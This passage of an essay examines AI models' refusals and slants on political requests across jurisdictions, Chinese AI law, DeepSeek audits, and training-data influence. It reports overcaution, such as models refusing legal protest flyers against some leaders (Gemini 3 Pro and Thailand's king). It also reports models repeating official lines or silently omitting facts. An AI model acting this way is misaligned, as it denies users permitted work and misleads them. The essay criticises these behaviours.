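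Two of the requests were for critical material: a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. The models refused 14% of these requests for the permissive jurisdictions and 34% for the restrictive ones. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) puts the figure for China at 45%. After adjustment for differences between models and targets, the estimated odds of a refusal were about nine times higher for the restrictive group. That estimate is rough because there were only ten jurisdictions, and the plausible range runs from about three to 27 times.

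| Model | Refusals, permissive jurisdictions | Refusals, restrictive jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast (xAI) | 0% | 0% |

The kind of government made almost no difference to GPT-5.2's refusals, so they seem to come from a rule about the subject or from general caution. Google's two models behaved quite differently from each other, which is evidence against a company-wide policy of deferring to foreign speech laws.

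The pattern also follows those laws only loosely. Taiwan has robust protection for speech, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten. Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5% of the requests about Taiwan, compared with 47.5% for the other permissive jurisdictions. Refusing to mock Taiwan's president does not serve Beijing's interests, so the model may have been avoiding a subject treated as sensitive in its training text. Turkey prosecutes people for insulting its president, but Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every requested flyer against him.

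Three more requests asked for a yes or no on whether a leader or institution had done a good job, whether the user should support it, and whether there were good reasons to join a protest against it. The models refused 41% of these requests in both groups. When they answered, they were more likely to recommend supporting permissive governments and more likely to say there were no good reasons to protest against restrictive ones.

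The protest finding reflects concern about risk as well as any deference to dictators. Of the 232 answers that advised against protesting in restrictive places, 57% mentioned risk in their reasoning, compared with 12% of the 145 such answers for permissive places. But the question was about the reasons for a protest, and those remain even when danger is a reason to stay at home. A few models also produced most of the difference. DeepSeek-V3 answered in the government's favour all 60 times it gave an opinion on China.

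The last two requests asked for a justification of violence against an authority and a limerick endorsing that violence. The models refused over 90% of these requests for both restrictive and permissive places, as one would expect from a hazard rule. Grok 4 Fast was an exception, refusing 89% for restrictive places but only 61% for permissive ones.

The study is limited to two requests for critical material, one language and one location. The researchers reached the models through cloud services, so people using the companies' own apps may get different results. They varied which leaders the flyers criticized but did not ask for flyers praising the same leaders. The study therefore shows that critics of some governments get less help, but not whether those governments' supporters get more.

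The researchers also could not tell why it happened. Suzor, one of the Board members behind the study, writes in *An Export We Don't Want* that poor checking by developers could explain many of the effects without any deliberate censorship. The Associated Press asked several developers about the findings and got no immediate reply, according to Tang (2026) in *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*.

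### What Chinese law requires

The cause is clearer for Chinese models because the government has published rules. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on August 15, 2023. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. The ban on harming the nation's image is viewpoint-based because praise of the nation cannot violate it.

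Under Article 17, a company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithms before release. In 2024, 238 services completed the filing. Officials also test how models answer politically sensitive questions, and companies that break the rules face penalties. The system combines licensing, in which the state approves a product in advance, with collateral censorship, in which it holds the company responsible for what the product writes.

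Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question 100 times. They based the questions on events that censors had suppressed on social media, human rights reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36%. No model from outside China refused more than 3% of the time. Some of the Chinese models' answers were worse than refusals. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

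Pan and Xu then considered explanations other than the law. If gaps in Chinese-language training text were the main cause, the Chinese models should have refused much less in English. They refused somewhat less, but the gap between Chinese and foreign models was far larger than the gap between languages. If the Chinese models were just less capable, or served customers with different tastes, they should also have done badly on 30 less sensitive topics, but the gap mostly closed on those topics. ChatGLM, the Chinese model with the fewest refusals, came out before the Measures took effect, though its academic origins might also explain why it refused less. As Pan and Xu acknowledge, this evidence doesn't prove that the law caused the refusals, but together with the text of the rules it makes a strong case that it did.

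### Auditing DeepSeek

Two audits tested DeepSeek's R1 model for political restrictions. In one, Naseh and colleagues distinguish "global" censorship, meaning refusals that nearly all models share, such as refusing to help with hacking, from "local" censorship, which is specific to one model. To measure local censorship, they generated 30 questions on each of 96 subjects that are sensitive in China. R1 gave a censored answer to every question on 66 of the subjects, and to more than 90% of the questions on 86.

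Most of these answers were not refusals. In a separate set of 10,030 prompts that the researchers kept because R1 censored them, 97% of the answers repeated a stock official position and 3% were refusals. When asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, R1 skipped its usual step-by-step reasoning and answered that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times. This is clear evidence of a viewpoint rule, because R1 addressed the subject but gave only the government's side.

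Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, found much lower figures. They asked R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 topics from articles that Chinese authorities had suppressed. It returned an error or a blank for 12 of them (1.9%). For another 72 (about 11%), the model's written reasoning addressed the topic but the final answer contained none of its key words. Neither problem occurred with 20 comparison topics, such as the death of Elizabeth II.

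The audits disagree largely because they counted different things. Naseh and colleagues would count a fluent statement of the official line on Taiwan, but Qiu and colleagues would not count it under either heading, since it mentions Taiwan. The lower figures therefore understate how often R1 takes the government's side. But the comparison topics had nothing to do with China, so they cannot show whether R1 avoids criticism of Chinese officials specifically or difficult Chinese subjects in general.

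R1's restrictions also apply outside China. DeepSeek published the model's weights, and Naseh and colleagues note that R1 still gives the official answers when people run it on their own machines. A user in Canada can therefore get the Chinese government's position from a computer that government doesn't control.

### Domestic leaders and silent omissions

Some Russian models, like some Chinese ones, are more likely to refuse questions about political figures from their own countries. Noels and colleagues collected models' descriptions of 2,371 political figures in up to six languages. Only 3.3% of about 156,000 answers were refusals, but DeepSeek and Qwen refused more often when asked about people born in China, and the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often when asked about people born in Russia.

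Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries. No American law requires these refusals. A company may avoid domestic politicians because customers and journalists care most about them, so a high refusal rate for these politicians does not prove that a government ordered the refusals.

Counting only refusals can also be misleading. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan seldom refused to discuss Chinese figures but often left out facts about them that at least 80% of the models mentioned. The study uses this majority in place of an objective standard, which does not exist. This works poorly for China, where the models agreed on an accusation of a serious crime for only nine of the 57 figures. Most of the models are Western, so a Chinese model may look evasive partly because it reflects different views about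 what matters.

### Four causes and four verdicts

When a law requires an AI company to omit information, as in China, the omission is censorship on any of the usual definitions. The state is chiefly responsible, but the company shares some of the blame. The Measures govern services offered to the public in mainland China, so DeepSeek may have had more choice about the version it offered elsewhere.

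A developer may also restrict its model in anticipation of a government order, because it hopes to sell in Saudi Arabia, for example, or fears for employees in Bangkok. This is collateral censorship if the company fears officials or lawsuits, and Kreimer's examples of internet providers show how readily companies comply before any court requires it. But a company far from the threat deserves more of the blame. The Oversight Board notes that social media companies sometimes hide a post only in the country whose law forbids it. A developer that worries about Thai law could similarly restrict its product only in Thailand.

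Third, a model may learn the pattern from text that a government has shaped. Waight, Yang and colleagues give the best evidence of this in *State media control influences large language models* (2026). They searched a large public collection of Chinese training text for articles that the state had scripted or curated. About 1.6% of the documents shared long passages with such articles, and for some political leaders and institutions the share reached 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer could not solve the problem by excluding those sites.

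The researchers then gave a small open model further training on scripted articles. After 6,400 examples, its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. Commercial models show signs of the same influence. Human raters compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions about China in Chinese and another language, and found the Chinese answer more favourable to the government in 75% of cases. Across 37 countries, models tended to give answers more favourable to a government in its own language where the press was less free.

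When text absorbed this way slants a model, the developer has been careless at worst. The government censored its own press, but nobody decided to censor the model's user. Developers should test for the slant and correct it, and they bear more responsibility for it once they know about it. The influence may also become deliberate. In August 2026, *El régimen chino quiere moldear a su medida los modelos* (Wang, 2026) reported on a Chinese plan to produce and export high-quality training data, which could carry a worldview with it.

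Finally, a model may reflect its developer's politics. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) compared how positively 19 models described 3,991 prominent people. The models' positions differed between regions, but American models also differed from one another on progressive values. American companies face the same federal law, so at least some of this variation probably comes from their own choices. A developer, like a magazine, is entitled to a political outlook, provided it does not hide that outlook from customers.

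These causes can operate together, and outputs alone rarely separate them, although a restriction that appears mainly in a single language suggests absorption.

### Censorship that nobody intended

One argument for the Oversight Board's phrase "censorship-by-proxy" is that Thai legislators intended to stop people from criticising the king. If their law led people to write cautiously, and that cautious text led a model to refuse a request in Brisbane, then the legislators achieved their aim there. The user doesn't get the flyer, whether or not anyone at Google wanted that result.

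The phrase also reflects how human rights standards apply to companies. Under the UN Guiding Principles, a business's responsibility depends on the harm it is involved in, not only on what it meant to do. If blame required intent, a developer could avoid it by never testing its model. Waight and colleagues add that a model "launders" official rhetoric by separating it from its source. A reader can discount a claim in a party newspaper but may trust the same claim from a chatbot.

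The argument against the phrase "censorship by proxy" is that a proxy normally acts for someone else. Kreimer used the phrase for officials who pressure internet companies, and nobody has shown that Thai officials pressured Google. Suppose a printer in Brisbane wrongly thinks that Thai law applies there and so turns away a customer. The law is part of his reason, but he is not Thailand's agent. Calling him a censor would also suggest the wrong remedy, because he needs correct information more than he needs to resist pressure.

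The objection is better on whether the word applies, but it understates the problem. One mistaken printer is a nuisance, but if most printers in Australia made the same mistake, critics of the king would struggle to get anything printed. "Censorship by proxy" fits when a government tries to shape foreign models, or when a company restricts speech to please a government. "Inherited restriction" is more accurate for a pattern that nobody intended, though the developer should still fix it.

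### The flyer against the King of Thailand

Gemini 3 Pro's refusal to write the flyer was unjustified, but the evidence does not show that Google censored the user. When the researchers named the leaders, the model wrote all five flyers requested against King Charles but refused four of five against King Vajiralongkorn. Both men are monarchs, so a rule against attacking royalty does not explain the difference.

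In nearly all its refusals about the kings of Thailand and Cambodia, the model's reasoning mentioned criminal penalties or laws against insulting the monarch. Such reasoning does not reliably show why a model refused, but here it suggests a plausible cause. Developers train models not to help people break the law, and a model whose training text also covers Thailand's law may apply that training to a flyer that is legal where the user lives. The training text alone is a weaker explanation, because the effect that Waight and colleagues found was strongest in the government's own language, while the Board asked in English, and because that effect was a more favourable tone rather than a refusal.

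The best defence of the refusal is that the request said there was a protest in Thailand, where someone who handed out the flyer could go to prison for years, and the model could not be sure where the user was. But a warning would deal with that danger and leave the decision to the protester, who may already know the law and think the cause worth the risk. Refusing also does not protect someone who plans to protest outside a Thai embassy in Australia.

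The user can still write the flyer, so the practical loss may be small, as it was for the person who wanted sexual fiction. But a developer can defend a ban on sexual fiction as a choice about its product, whereas no developer has publicly defended a rule that protects the King of Thailand but not the King of England. Google has had notice of the problem since July 2026. If it knowingly keeps the refusal in order to protect its business in Thailand, it will be a censor on Messina's definition, and much harder to excuse.

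### What neutrality can mean

Removing the developer's later training would not produce the neutral model that critics of slanted ones often ask for, because the text the model first learned from is not neutral either. The sociologist Hannah Waight told the Associated Press, in Tang's report, that a model learns from "information environments that have already been shaped by institutions and power". Removing state propaganda from that text would require deciding what counts as propaganda. Averaging many models, as Noels and colleagues did, only replaces one developer's outlook with the majority's.

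Even-handedness is a more modest goal, and testers can check it with paired requests. A model should be as willing to write for one side as for the other, put as much effort into it, and add warnings by the same standard. Applying the same criteria can still lead to different answers, as it should when a model is asked whether China and Chile respect press freedom. So the finding that models recommend supporting permissive governments more often is not by itself evidence of bias.

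Llama 4 Maverick, for example, was not even-handed. Whenever it gave an opinion, it answered that users should not support the restrictive governments, usually citing human rights. Yet it also answered that there were no good reasons to protest against Xi Jinping or Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. If human rights abuses are a reason to withhold support, they are also a reason to protest, even where protesting is dangerous.

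The paired test has its own weaknesses. A model can pass it by refusing every request. Somebody also has to decide which requests are comparable, and that decision can be political. It is easy to pair a flyer against abortion with one for abortion rights, but harder to find a counterpart for a flyer that denies a genocide, because a model may reasonably decline one side for being false. The test works best for cases like the flyers against two kings, in which the user wants the same kind of criticism of each and makes no disputed factual claim.

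A developer that fails the test has not broken the First Amendment, and under *Moody v. NetChoice* the government may not force it to balance its outputs. Users can choose another product. But a government can impose its own slant on every developer at once and penalise those that don't comply, and the officials who enforce it may be the people users want to criticise. This is the objection to China's "core socialist values". The same objection applies, less strongly, to the FTC's accuracy proposal, and to federal purchasing rules if officials extend them beyond the government's own chatbots.

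If Congress banned DeepSeek because it repeats Beijing's position on Taiwan, the ban would be viewpoint-based, and *Lamont v. Postmaster General* would support American readers who challenged it. A ban aimed at protecting users' data would be easier to defend, since the Supreme Court relied on that interest in 2025 when it upheld the law against TikTok's Chinese ownership. Congress could also require DeepSeek to tell users that Chinese law restricts its answers. This would help users judge the answers while leaving them free to keep reading.
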